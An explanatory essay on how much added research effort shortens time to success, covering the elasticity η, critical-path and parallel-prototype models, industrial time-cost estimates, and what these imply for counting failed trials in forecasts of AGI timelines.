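# How much more research effort shortens the time to success, and what this means for counting trials toward AGI

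## What the elasticity measures and why it decides how trials are counted

A research program that receives more money or more people usually reaches its goal sooner, though seldom in proportion to the increase. Planners and economists have tried to estimate this gain since the late 1950s, first for weapons programs and factories and more recently for artificial intelligence research. The elasticity of time to success with respect to effort, written η (eta), measures it. Suppose a project that would take ten years at its present size gets ten times the effort from the first day. It would take one year if η is 1, about 3.2 years if η is 0.5, about 6.3 years if η is 0.2, and still ten years if η is 0.

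Effort (E) is research input per year, counted in people or in money adjusted for wage changes. Time to success (T) is the calendar time from the start of sustained work until the program reaches a stated goal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in an input while the other inputs stay fixed. So η is the percentage by which T falls when E is 1% higher for the whole period. It does not describe a project that doubles its staff only in its last year. If η has the same value at every scale, multiplying effort by k divides the time by k^η. With η = 0.5, ten times the effort divides the time by 10^0.5, or about 3.16, which gives the 3.2 years above.

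The same rule works backwards. Suppose a project takes T₁ with effort E₁ and would take T₂ with effort E₂. The average elasticity between the two is

η = ln(T₁/T₂) / ln(E₂/E₁).

### Cost against time

The industrial studies report a different quantity, the time-cost elasticity ε (epsilon), which is the percentage rise in a project's total cost when its managers cut its duration by 1%. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) analyzed it with data on 29 product innovations. Teece (2008), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated it for 20 projects that set up manufacturing plants abroad with American technology.

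Getting from ε to η takes one identity. If a project pays for its effort year by year at a steady price, its total cost is effort multiplied by time, C = E × T, and effort is therefore C/T. Now cut T by 1%. Total cost rises by ε%, by definition, and the project spends it over a period 1% shorter, so effort per year has to rise by (1 + ε)%. If (1 + ε)% more effort buys a 1% cut in time, then 1% more effort buys

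η = 1/(1 + ε).

If ε is 0, speed costs nothing extra and η is 1. If ε is 1, η is 0.5, and if ε is 4, η is 0.2.

| ε | η | Ten-year project with twice the effort | Ten-year project with ten times the effort | Total cost with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0 years | 1.0 year | unchanged |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.1 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8.7 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 times |
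| no finite value | 0 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 times |

The elasticity ε measures how strongly a project's total cost responds to shortening it, so a higher ε means that extra effort saves less time. Errors in low estimates of ε do more damage than errors in high ones, because raising ε from 0 to 1 halves η, while raising it from 4 to 5 only lowers η from 0.20 to 0.17. ε can also be negative. A project that is moving slowly because it has too few people may cost less in total if it is sped up, and its η is then above 1.

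Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives a small example on which to try the formula. A laboratory has ten possible approaches to a problem. Each has a 20% chance of working, costs M and takes one period. If the laboratory runs all ten at once, it finishes in one period, spends 10M and has an 89% chance of success. If it runs them one after another and stops at the first success, it has the same 89% chance, but Scherer's formulas give an expected cost of about 4.5M and an expected duration of about 4.5 periods, including the case in which all ten fail. Running all ten at once therefore cuts the time by a factor of 4.46 and raises the cost by a factor of 2.24, which makes the average ε about 0.54 and η about 0.65. We can also calculate η directly. Spending per period is ten times higher and the time falls by a factor of 4.46, so η is ln 4.46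 divided by ln 10, which is again 0.65.

The identity C = E × T fails where a large part of the cost is a one-off purchase, such as a test range or a prototype. Where rushing raises prices, for instance through overtime pay, the resulting η is an elasticity with respect to money, and the elasticity with respect to people is higher.

### The rate of progress

Growth economists measure the percentage by which today's rate of progress rises when research effort rises by 1% today. This percentage is the parallelization exponent, λ (lambda). It comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which the rate of technological progress depends on the amount of research labor, raised to the power λ, and on the existing level of technology. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" because when it is below 1, people working at the same time partly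 duplicate one another's work, and doubling research less than doubles the rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that a second factory makes a second batch of goods, whereas a second team doing the same research produces only another copy of the same blueprint, which is worth almost nothing.

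Under two conditions λ and η are the same number. Let A be the level of technology, and write its rate of progress as E^λ × f(A), where f(A) covers whatever past progress does to the difficulty of the next step. A small advance dA then takes a time of dA / (E^λ × f(A)). Add up these times from the starting level to the goal. If effort is constant, E^λ is the same in every term and comes out of the sum. What remains, call it Q, depends only on where the project starts and where it has to get to. So

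T = Q / E^λ,

and 1% more effort shortens the project by λ%. The conditions are constant effort and a fixed amount of required progress.

The elasticity does not depend on the function f(A). Ideas may get harder to find as a field advances, which makes Q larger and the project longer but does not change the proportion by which extra people shorten it. Evidence that a field needs ever more researchers to keep up its pace is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a low η. In practice, as Trammell points out, an experiment on groups of AI agents would have to separate diminishing returns to parallel effort from the growing difficulty of the problem.

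λ and η differ widely when effort grows over time. Suppose λ is 1, so that adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive, and effort grows by 11% a year toward a goal that takes sixty years to reach. Most of the work then falls in the last two decades. Doubling effort in every year brings the goal forward by only the time effort takes to double, between six and seven years, whereas doubling a program of constant size would save thirty. Measured over that doubling, η is about 0.17 although λ is 1. For this reason alone, estimates of λ from growing fields can disagree with estimates of η from single projects.

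### Large increases, and money versus people

A single value of η may hold only over a limited range. Jones-type models usually treat the elasticities as constants, but Cunningham and colleagues decline to assume this, and Trammell argues that elasticities cannot stay constant for large increases in effort. In Trammell's example, a robot factory using today's tools will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. Such work includes serial steps, which cannot start until earlier work is finished and which take some minimum time at any headcount.

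In a hypothetical ten-year project, two years are serial and the other eight shrink in exact proportion to effort.

- With 1% more effort, η is 0.8.
- With twice the effort the project takes six years, an average η of 0.74.
- With ten times the effort it takes 2.8 years, an average of 0.55.
- With a hundred times the effort it takes just under 2.1 years, an average of 0.34.

Someone who measured η on the doubling and applied it to the hundredfold increase would predict about four months. The limit is even stricter in Scherer's laboratory, where more spending cannot shorten the project below one period once all ten approaches are running. An estimate of η should always be reported with the size of the increase it was measured on.

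The elasticity should also come with a unit, such as money or people, because headcount does not rise in proportion to spending. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage data on American scientific personnel and found that government R&D spending raised their pay significantly, above all in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Salaries make up most R&D spending, and the supply of researchers responds little to pay, so much of a larger budget goes to higher wages. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If a budget doubles and wages rise by 30% in response, headcount grows by 54%. With an η of 0.5 for people, the project then gets 19% shorter, compared with 29% if headcount had doubled.

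For AI the adjustment is harder, because wages are the smaller part of spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that staff accounted for less than 25% of spending at three AI companies, while computing for research and for running models took 54 to 62%. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as growth in spending minus growth in input prices, and they note that no ready-made price index fits, because computing gets cheaper quickly and researchers do not. According to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, some frontier companies at least double their employees every year and triple the capital they receive. After two years at those rates, a company would have four times as many people and receive nine times as much money. If this halved the time to reach a comparable goal, η would be 0.5 measured in people and 0.32 measured in money without adjusting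 for prices.

### Counting failures

η matters to forecasters who estimate the chance of success from a record of failure. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers had pursued AGI since the field's founding in 1956 and had not built it by the end of 2020. Davidson treated that history as a run of failed trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and estimated the probability of AGI by 2036. The estimate depends on what counts as one trial. If each calendar year is a trial, there were 64 failures, and the next 16 years add a quarter as many trials. But researchers did far more work in recent years than in early ones. If the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, Davidson's central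 assumption, the last ten years before 2020 contain about 65% of all the researcher-years since 1956, and the 16 years after 2020 contain more than four times as many as the whole period before. Davidson's central probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials and 8% with a unit based on researcher-years. Later data show continued growth, though the pace depends on whom one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows yearly AI publications rising from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 9% a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the frontier companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025.

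The right unit for counting trials depends on how far effort can substitute for time. The forecaster Carl Shulman has argued that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high now because the field is moving through so much of the range of possible inputs each year. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* quotes the argument and replies that it holds only if all the necessary inputs are growing, that many new researchers think alike and work on variations of existing ideas, and that "sequential progress can barely be sped up with more bodies." Shulman's argument requires a high λ, while the reply asserts a low one. If λ is close to 1, a thousand people working for one year accomplish about as much as one person working for a thousand years, so it makes sense to count researcher-years. Calendar years are the better unit if λ is close to 0, because adding researchers then does little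 to increase a year's progress. Davidson's researcher-year unit rests on a version of Jones's equation with no exponent on the number of researchers, which sets λ at exactly 1.

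## Critical paths and parallel attempts: the first models, 1957 to 1966

In the 1950s, the US Air Force and Navy were developing ballistic missiles and supersonic aircraft in competition with the Soviet Union, and their planners had to decide how much to spend to finish a month sooner. Most of the early models of how far effort can replace time came out of that work. Economists at RAND, a research corporation that advised the Air Force, studied its development projects, and a team at Harvard Business School spent three years researching how the government acquires weapons. The critical path method came from industry instead. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) traces it to December 1956 and an exploratory scheduling project at the chemical company DuPont.

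### Crashing the longest chain

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) represents a project as a network of arrows. Each arrow is a job, and a job can start only after all the jobs leading into it have ended. The longest chain of jobs from start to finish is the critical path, and a delay anywhere on it delays the whole project by the same amount. The other jobs have some slack. Every job has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible with any amount of labor. Between these limits, finishing the job faster costs more.

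A planner who wants an earlier finish first spends money on the critical job with the lowest cost per day saved. As the critical path shrinks to the length of other chains, those chains become critical too, and the planner has to speed up several jobs at once. This continues until every job on some critical chain is at its crash duration, when spending more can no longer shorten the project.

A hypothetical project costs $100,000 and has three jobs. Job A takes six weeks, and job B, which must follow it, takes eight. Job C runs alongside them and takes twelve, so the project lasts fourteen weeks. Extra spending can shorten A to four weeks at $1,000 per week saved, B to five weeks at $3,000 and C to nine weeks at $2,000. The planner starts with A, which shortens the project to twelve weeks for $2,000. Each further week saved costs $5,000, because both chains now take twelve weeks and B and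 C must both speed up. At nine weeks the project costs $117,000 and cannot get any shorter. Under the conversion η = 1/(1 + ε), η is 0.89 for the cut from fourteen weeks to twelve, 0.68 for the cut from twelve to nine, and 0 from then on.

DuPont's first full test gave a similar value for the early cuts. The test covered a $10 million chemical plant with 393 construction jobs, and only about 10% of them were critical. Kelley and Walker calculated that the plant could be ready two months earlier than the traditional estimate at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1% more direct cost. They give the original duration only as N months. If it was between two and three years, the second two-month cut had an ε of 0.10 to 0.16 and an η of 0.86 to 0.91. DuPont did not use the test team's schedules to run the construction, so these results were only calculated.

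They also apply only to money spent on speeding up critical jobs. Kelley and Walker thought managers usually responded to pressure by speeding up every job, which wastes the money spent on the 90% of jobs that aren't critical. A whole research field is probably closer to that situation, because nobody knows in advance which problems lie on its critical path.

At DuPont's Louisville works, the critical path method cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93, and Kelley and Walker expected faster work on critical jobs to cut it to 78. Most of the first saving came from better planning, so it should not count as a return to effort. A better guide to the effect of adding people is a schedule that called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. Fitting the work to the smaller crew lengthened the critical path by about 20%. Having 3.4 times as many mechanics would therefore have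 shortened the project by a factor of 1.2, an η of only 0.15. This estimate covers a single trade at its busiest, and more workers in every trade would presumably have saved more time.

### A fixed serial part

The network can be reduced to two numbers, the time that no amount of staff can shorten and the work that people can divide among themselves. If S is the first and P is the time the second would take at the original level of effort, then

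T = S + P/E,

where E is effort as a multiple of the original. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits what extra processors can do for it. Differentiating T with respect to E gives

η = (P/E) / (S + P/E).

So η is the share of the project's duration spent on divisible work, and it falls as effort increases. The table uses the ten-year project from the previous section, in which S is 2 years and P is 8.

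| Effort | Time to success | η at that level of effort | Total cost, in years of the original effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 0.80 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 years | 0.67 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 years | 0.50 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.8 years | 0.29 | 28 |
| 100 | 2.08 years | 0.04 | 208 |

No amount of effort can shorten the project to less than 2 years. At tenfold effort, η has fallen from 0.80 to 0.29. This is well below its average over the whole increase, because the average includes the early stages, when added effort saved more time. If a program has already grown a great deal, its next doubling should therefore save less time than its past doublings did on average, unless better technology has shortened the serial steps in the meantime.

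The last column includes the cost of the full staff even while most of them wait for a serial step to end. Suppose the managers could lend nine-tenths of the people to other projects during those two years. Tenfold staffing would then cost no more in total than the original plan, ε would be 0, and the conversion formula would give an η of 1 all the way down to the two-year limit. The critical path method assigns costs to jobs, so its costs behave more like this case. A low ε measured from project accounts therefore doesn't rule out a hard minimum duration just below the range anyone has tried.

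### Several attempts at one problem

A project made up of many jobs can finish no sooner than its slowest chain of jobs. In 1958 the Navy built a scheduling system, PERT, to track the roughly 3,000 contractors and agencies working on the Polaris missile. PERT took an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration for each job, then used the averages to calculate the schedule. As Kelley and Walker pointed out, this makes the predicted dates too early. If two jobs run side by side and each is equally likely to take one month or three, each takes two months on average, but finishing both takes two and a half months on average.

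When several teams attack the same problem and only one needs to succeed, the project takes only as long as the fastest team. Economists at RAND thought weapons development was often like this, because nobody could tell beforehand which design would work. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies of military projects. Of six recent fighter aircraft, four ended up with a different engine than planned, and three with a different military role. Building and testing a preliminary jet engine might cost $5 to $15 million, while serious problems could still turn up after $150 million had been spent. Klein advised pursuing multiple approaches to the difficult problems and testing rudimentary hardware early.

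In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson turned the idea into a mathematical model for RAND, and a 1961 article brought it to economists. Nelson's example is a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good (probability 0.4) or poor. Completing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds n prototypes at once and completes a good design if it has one. It completes a poor one only if all n are poor, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. The expected duration is therefore 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months, and the expected cost is 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ million dollars. In the table, η compares each row with the row above it, measuring effort as average spending per month.

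| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected duration | η for the added prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 1.20 |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 0.74 |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | 0.49 |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | 0.33 |

The second prototype saves both time and money, so its η is above 1. Each one after that saves less, and the project takes at least 40 months however many are built. If a month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports RAND's more general conclusion that the benefit of another trial drops quickly after three or four.

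The value of η above 1 depends on a weak comparison because, as Scherer (2011) observes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Nelson never considered building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds one prototype at a time, replacing it if it is poor and trying up to three in total, it spends an expected $80.4 million over 65.7 months. Building two at once costs more than this but takes less time, and η for the change is 0.74.

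The value of parallel work also depends on how uncertain development is, and Klein and Scherer disagreed about that. In a comment on Klein's paper, Scherer guessed that less than 30% of the departures from planned time and cost in the Harvard cases came from technical difficulties that were both unforeseeable and unavoidable. One fighter went through four engines, but its developers knew from the start that it might use any of them. Klein wanted far more evidence before accepting the figure and replied that the right decision usually looks clear only afterwards. Neither had the data to settle the question. If Scherer was right, managers can often pick a good approach and put their best people on it, and a second approach adds little.

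### Why faster costs more

In *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), a book from the Harvard project, Peck and Scherer used histories of twelve weapons programs and seven commercial developments. They proposed that a developer can trade money for time along a curve, and they gave three reasons for its slope. Each addition of staff saves less time than the one before. A developer in a hurry starts later steps before earlier tests have yielded all their information, so some of that work turns out wrong. Parallel approaches cost money, and most turn out to be unnecessary.

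The first two reasons correspond to crowding and to serial steps. People can start a later step in a serial chain early by guessing the result of the step before it, but they have to redo work when the guess is wrong. The minimum duration S therefore depends partly on how much wasted work the people running a program will accept, at least until they reach a step that nobody can start on a guess.

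Peck and Scherer's curve also had a part where slower projects cost more, because overhead continues for as long as the project does. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, told an informal meeting in the early 1960s that there was no trade-off between time and cost, and that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer took this as a claim about the overhead part of the curve. A program on that part has an η above 1, like the understaffed project in the previous section, and presumably does not stay there long once its managers notice.

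In the 1966 paper, Scherer set out to show that uncertainty alone, without any crowding, makes speed expensive. The model has five assumptions. Every approach has the same chance of success, which does not depend on which other approaches the laboratory tries or in what order. Any success solves the problem, so further successes are worth nothing. All approaches cost the same, and each takes exactly one period.

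As in the ten-approach example, a team that works in sequence saves the cost of every approach it has not reached when one succeeds. The more approaches it runs per period, the more of this saving it gives up, and the cost rises at an increasing rate as the schedule gets shorter, which makes the trade-off convex. In Scherer's calculations, running everything in one period costs 1.4 times as much as spreading it over 25 periods if the plan has a 50% chance of succeeding overall, and 4.3 times as much if the chance is 99%. Spending per period is 25 times higher in both cases, so expected duration falls by factors of about 18 and 5.8, and η is 0.90 for the first plan and 0.55 for the second. Parallel work shortens the second plan less because that plan contains many approaches that a sequential team would probably never have reached.

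Scherer also calculated how to schedule sixty approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, over six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 approaches in successive periods, because an early success makes the larger later batches unnecessary. But it costs only 3.3% less than running ten in every period. The exact distribution of effort across periods matters much less than the total, which makes it easier to estimate η from programs whose staffing varied.

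Scherer then relaxed the assumptions and found that the curve stays convex when approaches differ in cost and chance of success. Learning from earlier failures makes the sequential schedule even cheaper. The main exception is that simultaneous approaches may help one another. Teams may exchange ideas, a larger program may get specialized equipment on better terms, and rivalry may make people work harder. Cost could then fall as the project speeds up, though Scherer expected this only among very slow schedules. Running everything at once also has an advantage when solutions differ in quality, because the laboratory can choose the best of several successes. Scherer had little evidence on how strong these effects are, because nobody repeats a research project under controlled conditions with a different budget, and measured time-cost elasticities for industrial projects first appeared in 1971.

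### The elasticity when each attempt is a long shot

The model becomes simpler if the laboratory never runs out of approaches and keeps going until one succeeds. If each approach has a 1% chance of success per period and the laboratory runs k of them at once, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given period is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, and the expected time to success is 1/(1 − 0.99ᵏ) periods.

| Approaches at once | Chance of success per period | Expected time | η over the tenfold step |
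|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 periods | |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 periods | 0.98 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.6 periods | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.0 period | 0.20 |

With ten approaches, two successes in the same period are rare, so almost none of the extra effort is wasted. With a thousand, about ten approaches succeed in the first period, and nine of them were unnecessary. The chance of success per period determines η, which is 0.95 when that chance is 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.26 at 90%. So η is close to 1 while success in any one period is unlikely, and it falls toward 0 as the expected time to success approaches one period, the minimum for any attempt.

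In a footnote to the 1966 paper, Scherer says that p could equally be the chance that a single man-year of research succeeds, and the results would be the same. Each researcher-year without success then counts as one failed trial, as in Davidson's forecast 55 years later. A field that has worked for decades without success, with a small chance each year, would be in the upper rows of the table, where ten people working for one year are worth nearly as much as one person working for ten. The argument requires each attempt to be short. If a serious attempt at AGI takes ten years from start to finish, a thousand simultaneous attempts still take ten years.

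### When the attempts are not independent

The high values of η also depend on Scherer's second assumption, that each approach's chance of success is independent of the others. Suppose instead that every approach needs the same outside condition, such as a sufficiently pure material, and that this condition holds at random in one period out of ten. When it holds, each approach has a 10% chance of success. Otherwise none can work. A single approach still has a 1% chance per period and an expected time of 100 periods. But ten approaches take 15.4 periods, a hundred take 10.0, and a thousand do no better. Over the three tenfold steps, η is 0.81, 0.19 and 0. The shared condition raises the minimum expected time from one period to ten, although an observer looking at one approach at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

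Parallel attempts help much less when they all depend on the same theory. The laboratory in the previous section had ten approaches with a 20% chance each and an 89% chance that at least one would work. Suppose instead that all ten rest on one theory, which has a 40% chance of being right, and that each approach works half the time if the theory is right and never if it is wrong. Each still has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one works is now only 40%. If a team tries the approaches one at a time and the first three fail, the probability that the theory is right falls to about 8%, and the team can try another theory with most of its money unspent. A team that runs all ten at once learns that the theory is probably wrong only after paying for all of them. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, later objected to crash programs on similar grounds and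 wanted the government to treat research funding as a series of decisions.

Scherer thought that shared mistakes were common within a single organization, where parallel teams tend to keep to the "fairly narrow conceptual line" that its professional leaders favor. His example was the Air Force's early preference for heat sinks, which absorb heat as a warhead reenters the atmosphere. Separate organizations should share fewer mistakes, although they may all read the same papers and hire from the same universities.

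The wartime atomic bomb project, the best-known case of parallel development, violates the assumption of independent attempts in another way. Nelson had used it to illustrate the parallel strategy, and its leaders began by treating the methods of enriching uranium as competitors. By the spring of 1944, none of the methods had reached a sufficient enrichment rate. Lenfle recounts that the leaders then added thermal diffusion, which they had earlier discarded, and linked three processes in a chain, each feeding the next. No single approach had to succeed alone, so having several under way was worth more than a model of independent attempts would predict. The gain came from running the processes in series, and it depended on each producing the same material at a different concentration.

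Extra attempts may also be worse than the earlier ones. In his comment on Klein's paper, Scherer warned that pursuing many approaches spreads a small number of first-rate scientists too thinly, and reported cases in which project managers faced so many technical alternatives that decisions broke down. A model that gives every approach the same chance of success leaves out both problems.

Ordinary duplication lowers η only if the duplicated share of the work grows with the size of the field. If a third of researchers always repeat someone else's work, a long search takes about 50% longer at every scale, and doubling the staff gives the same proportional gain as before. But the duplicated share usually does grow, even when researchers choose projects independently. Scherer simulated this in the 2011 paper by throwing darts at random at a board with 100 cells, each standing for a possible project.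 Five throws seldom hit the same cell twice, but about 36 out of 100 throws landed on a cell already hit. This is the stepping-on-toes effect behind a λ below 1. The effect would be stronger if the number of distinct approaches rose only with the square root of the number of researchers. If each approach had a 1% chance of success per period, going from 1 to 100 researchers would then cut the expected time from 100 periods to 10.5 instead of 1.6, and η over that increase would be 0.49 instead of 0.90.

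## Time-cost elasticities measured in industrial projects since 1971

Scherer had shown theoretically that a research project's expected cost rises at an increasing rate as its schedule gets shorter. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) asked how much companies could shorten the time to market by spending more. They wrote that economists had little or no information on this outside a few areas, and they set out to collect some on 29 product innovations.

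### Asking the managers

A company develops a given product only once, so its accounts show one duration and one cost. For the rest of the curve, Mansfield and colleagues relied on managers' estimates of what a project would have cost if it had gone faster or slower. Economists working with such estimates usually fit a curve of the form

C = V × exp[φ / (T/α − 1)].

Here V is the lowest possible cost, which the project approaches when nobody is in a hurry, α is the shortest possible duration, and φ (phi) sets how steeply the cost climbs in between. Differentiating gives the time-cost elasticity:

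ε = φ × (T/α) / (T/α − 1)².

The table shows a hypothetical project that cannot take less than two years and has a φ of 0.5, with η = 1/(1 + ε).

| Duration | Total cost | Spending per year | ε | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 4 years | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 years | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 years | 5.8 | 13.8 | 10 | 0.09 |

A project's elasticity can therefore take almost any value, depending on how hard its managers are already pushing it. Going from six years to two and a half takes about 14 times the spending per year. The average η over that change is 0.33, less than half its value for the first small cut.

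This makes the measured values hard to carry from one setting to another, because companies don't pick their speed at random. In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield and colleagues compared the actual durations with the ones that would have earned the highest expected profit. A company seeking that profit keeps accelerating until saving one more month costs as much as a month's delay would lose. At that point

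ε = D × T / C,

where D is the loss from each year of delay. A three-year project that costs $10 million and loses $3 million for each year of delay would stop at an ε of 0.9, or an η of 0.53. If a rival appears and D doubles, the company moves further up its curve and ε rises, though by less than double, since T is now shorter and C larger. A measured elasticity partly reflects how much speed was worth to the companies in the sample. Developers in a close race probably work at a point where speed is more expensive, and their η would then be lower than an ordinary manufacturer's even if both faced the same curve.

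The chapter also examined how far companies overlapped project stages and how this affected costs. Overlapping is one of the cheaper ways to save time. Suppose a project has two two-year stages, and the second starts a year early based on a guess about the first stage's result. The project takes three years instead of four. If wrong guesses add 10% to the total cost, ε is 0.33 and η is 0.75. If the guesses are usually wrong and the rework adds 50%, ε is 1.4 and η is 0.42.

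In a 1977 *Management Science* study, Teece applied the same idea to building manufacturing plants abroad. In the 20 projects, ε was higher for technology that nobody had used commercially before, for large projects and for larger firms. Teece saw some similarity to what determined the elasticities in technological innovation. The result for new technology matters most here, and it means a lower η. Engineers building a plant with an established process are organizing known jobs, but with a new process they often have to see one part working before they can design the next.

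Twenty projects is a small sample for separating these influences, though, because larger firms also tend to run larger projects. Large firms may also show a higher ε because of the speed they chose. If they had more sales to lose from a late start, the profit rule would have led them to choose a faster, more expensive point on their time-cost curves, where ε is higher, even if they handled extra staff no differently.

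Graves (1989), in *The time-cost tradeoff in research and development*, reviewed the empirical work up to then and estimated that cutting development time by 1% raises cost by roughly 1 to 2%. This gives an η between 0.5 and 0.33. At 0.33, twice the effort would shorten a ten-year project to 7.9 years, and ten times the effort would shorten it to 4.6 years if η stayed constant over so large an increase. Both values of η are far below the 0.86 to 0.91 calculated for DuPont's chemical plant. This may be partly because DuPont's planners had a complete list of the jobs and could limit extra spending to the critical ones, which developers of a new product can seldom do.

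### Comparing different projects

A researcher can also compare the recorded costs and durations of many projects, instead of asking managers to imagine another schedule. The economist Frank Lichtenberg worked with Defense Department data on Independent R&D, which is research that military contractors choose and run themselves and charge partly to their government contracts as overhead. But in records of this kind, longer projects generally cost more, whereas in a time-cost trade-off a longer schedule saves money.

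The two facts are compatible because the long projects are mostly the hard ones. Suppose an easy project takes four people one year and a hard one takes ten people four years. The hard project costs ten times as much and lasts four times as long, so between the two projects, cost rises about 1.7% for each 1% increase in duration. Treating this as a trade-off would mean entering an ε of −1.7 in the conversion formula and getting a negative η, as if extra people had slowed the work down. If the true η is 0.5 for both projects, the hard one contains 6.3 times as much work as the easy one. Four people would have taken 6.3 years to finish it and used 25 person-years of labor instead of 40, so shortening it to four years did raise the cost.

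A larger sample doesn't remove this problem. A researcher would need projects of equal difficulty, or budget changes unrelated to how the work was going. Managers often add people to a project because it is late, so large teams coincide with long delays in the data, and the estimate of η is too low.

Comparisons between firms have a similar problem. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, asked 50 Japanese and 75 American firms in six industries how much time and money they needed to bring out a new product or process, from the start of applied research to the first sale. According to the American firms, American innovations took 6% longer than Japanese ones and cost 10% more. The Japanese firms put the differences at 18% and 23%. The firms had fairly precise data on their own projects but sometimes relied on executives' judgment about rivals. Both groups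 reported a large Japanese lead in machinery and little or no difference in speed in chemicals.

The Japanese firms were both faster and cheaper. If we treated an American project as a slower version of the Japanese one, ε would be −1.6 on the American figures and −1.3 on the Japanese ones. The conversion formula would again give a negative η, because the Japanese firms also spent about 4% less per year of project. For industrial robots, the same calculation gives a more plausible answer, which makes it easier to misuse. Japanese producers developed a comparable robot 20 to 30% faster than American ones with about 10% fewer resources, so they spent more per year, and η would be between 1.4 and 1.9. But the producers differed in much more than spending per year, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that spending.

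Mansfield's further results suggest that the difference came from how firms used outside technology. In a second sample, of 30 Japanese firms each paired with an American firm of similar size in the same industry, the Japanese lead appeared only in innovations based on technology from outside the firm. When the technology was developed inside the firm, time and cost did not differ significantly. *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation*, Mansfield's longer account of the research from the same year, gives the same result. Japanese firms needed about 25% less time and 50% less money when they built on outside technology than when they built on their own, whereas American firms saved little of either.

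In the formula T = Q/E^λ, outside technology reduces Q, the amount of work left to do. The Japanese firms spent a third less per year on these projects. If λ was 0.4, this alone would have made the projects take 18% longer, so the work must have shrunk by about 36% for them to finish 25% sooner. A company that uses a small budget to catch up with a leader may likewise have had less left to discover, so its speed doesn't show that the leader's larger budget was wasted.

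Some of the cost difference came from marketing rather than development. American firms spent 17% of the cost of an innovation on marketing before the launch, compared with 8% for Japanese firms. Mansfield calculated that cutting the American share to the Japanese level, with other spending unchanged, would have removed about 60% of the Japanese cost advantage.

### Time compression diseconomies

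Management scholars call the extra cost of speed "time compression diseconomies". Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool introduced the term in 1989 to explain why a company with plenty of money cannot quickly copy a rival's know-how or reputation. They argued that spending on research at a given rate adds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for half as long, which means λ is below 1. Doubling effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so doubling it for half as long yields 2^(λ − 1) times the original progress. With a λ of 0.5, the faster program produces 71% as much know-how for the same money.

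Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, simulated how a company builds up such a resource. They traced the cost of haste to the productivity of the process, its cycle time and limits on how much an organization can absorb at once. The cycle time has the same effect as a serial step. The project models of the 1950s and 1960s mostly left out the absorption limits.

Suppose a program needs 100 researcher-years of work, with no duplication, so that λ is 1. Its ten researchers would take ten years. A sponsor then offers to fund 100 researchers, but newcomers need supervision, so each year the program can add only half as many people as it already has. Staff grows from 10 to 15 in the second year, 22 or 23 in the third, 34 in the fourth and 51 in the fifth. The program finishes after about 4.4 years, whereas 100 researchers from the first day would have finished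 in one. Measured against the tenfold increase in available funding, η is 0.36, even though no work is duplicated. The hiring limit matters less in a program that lasts for decades, because hiring takes up a smaller share of the time.

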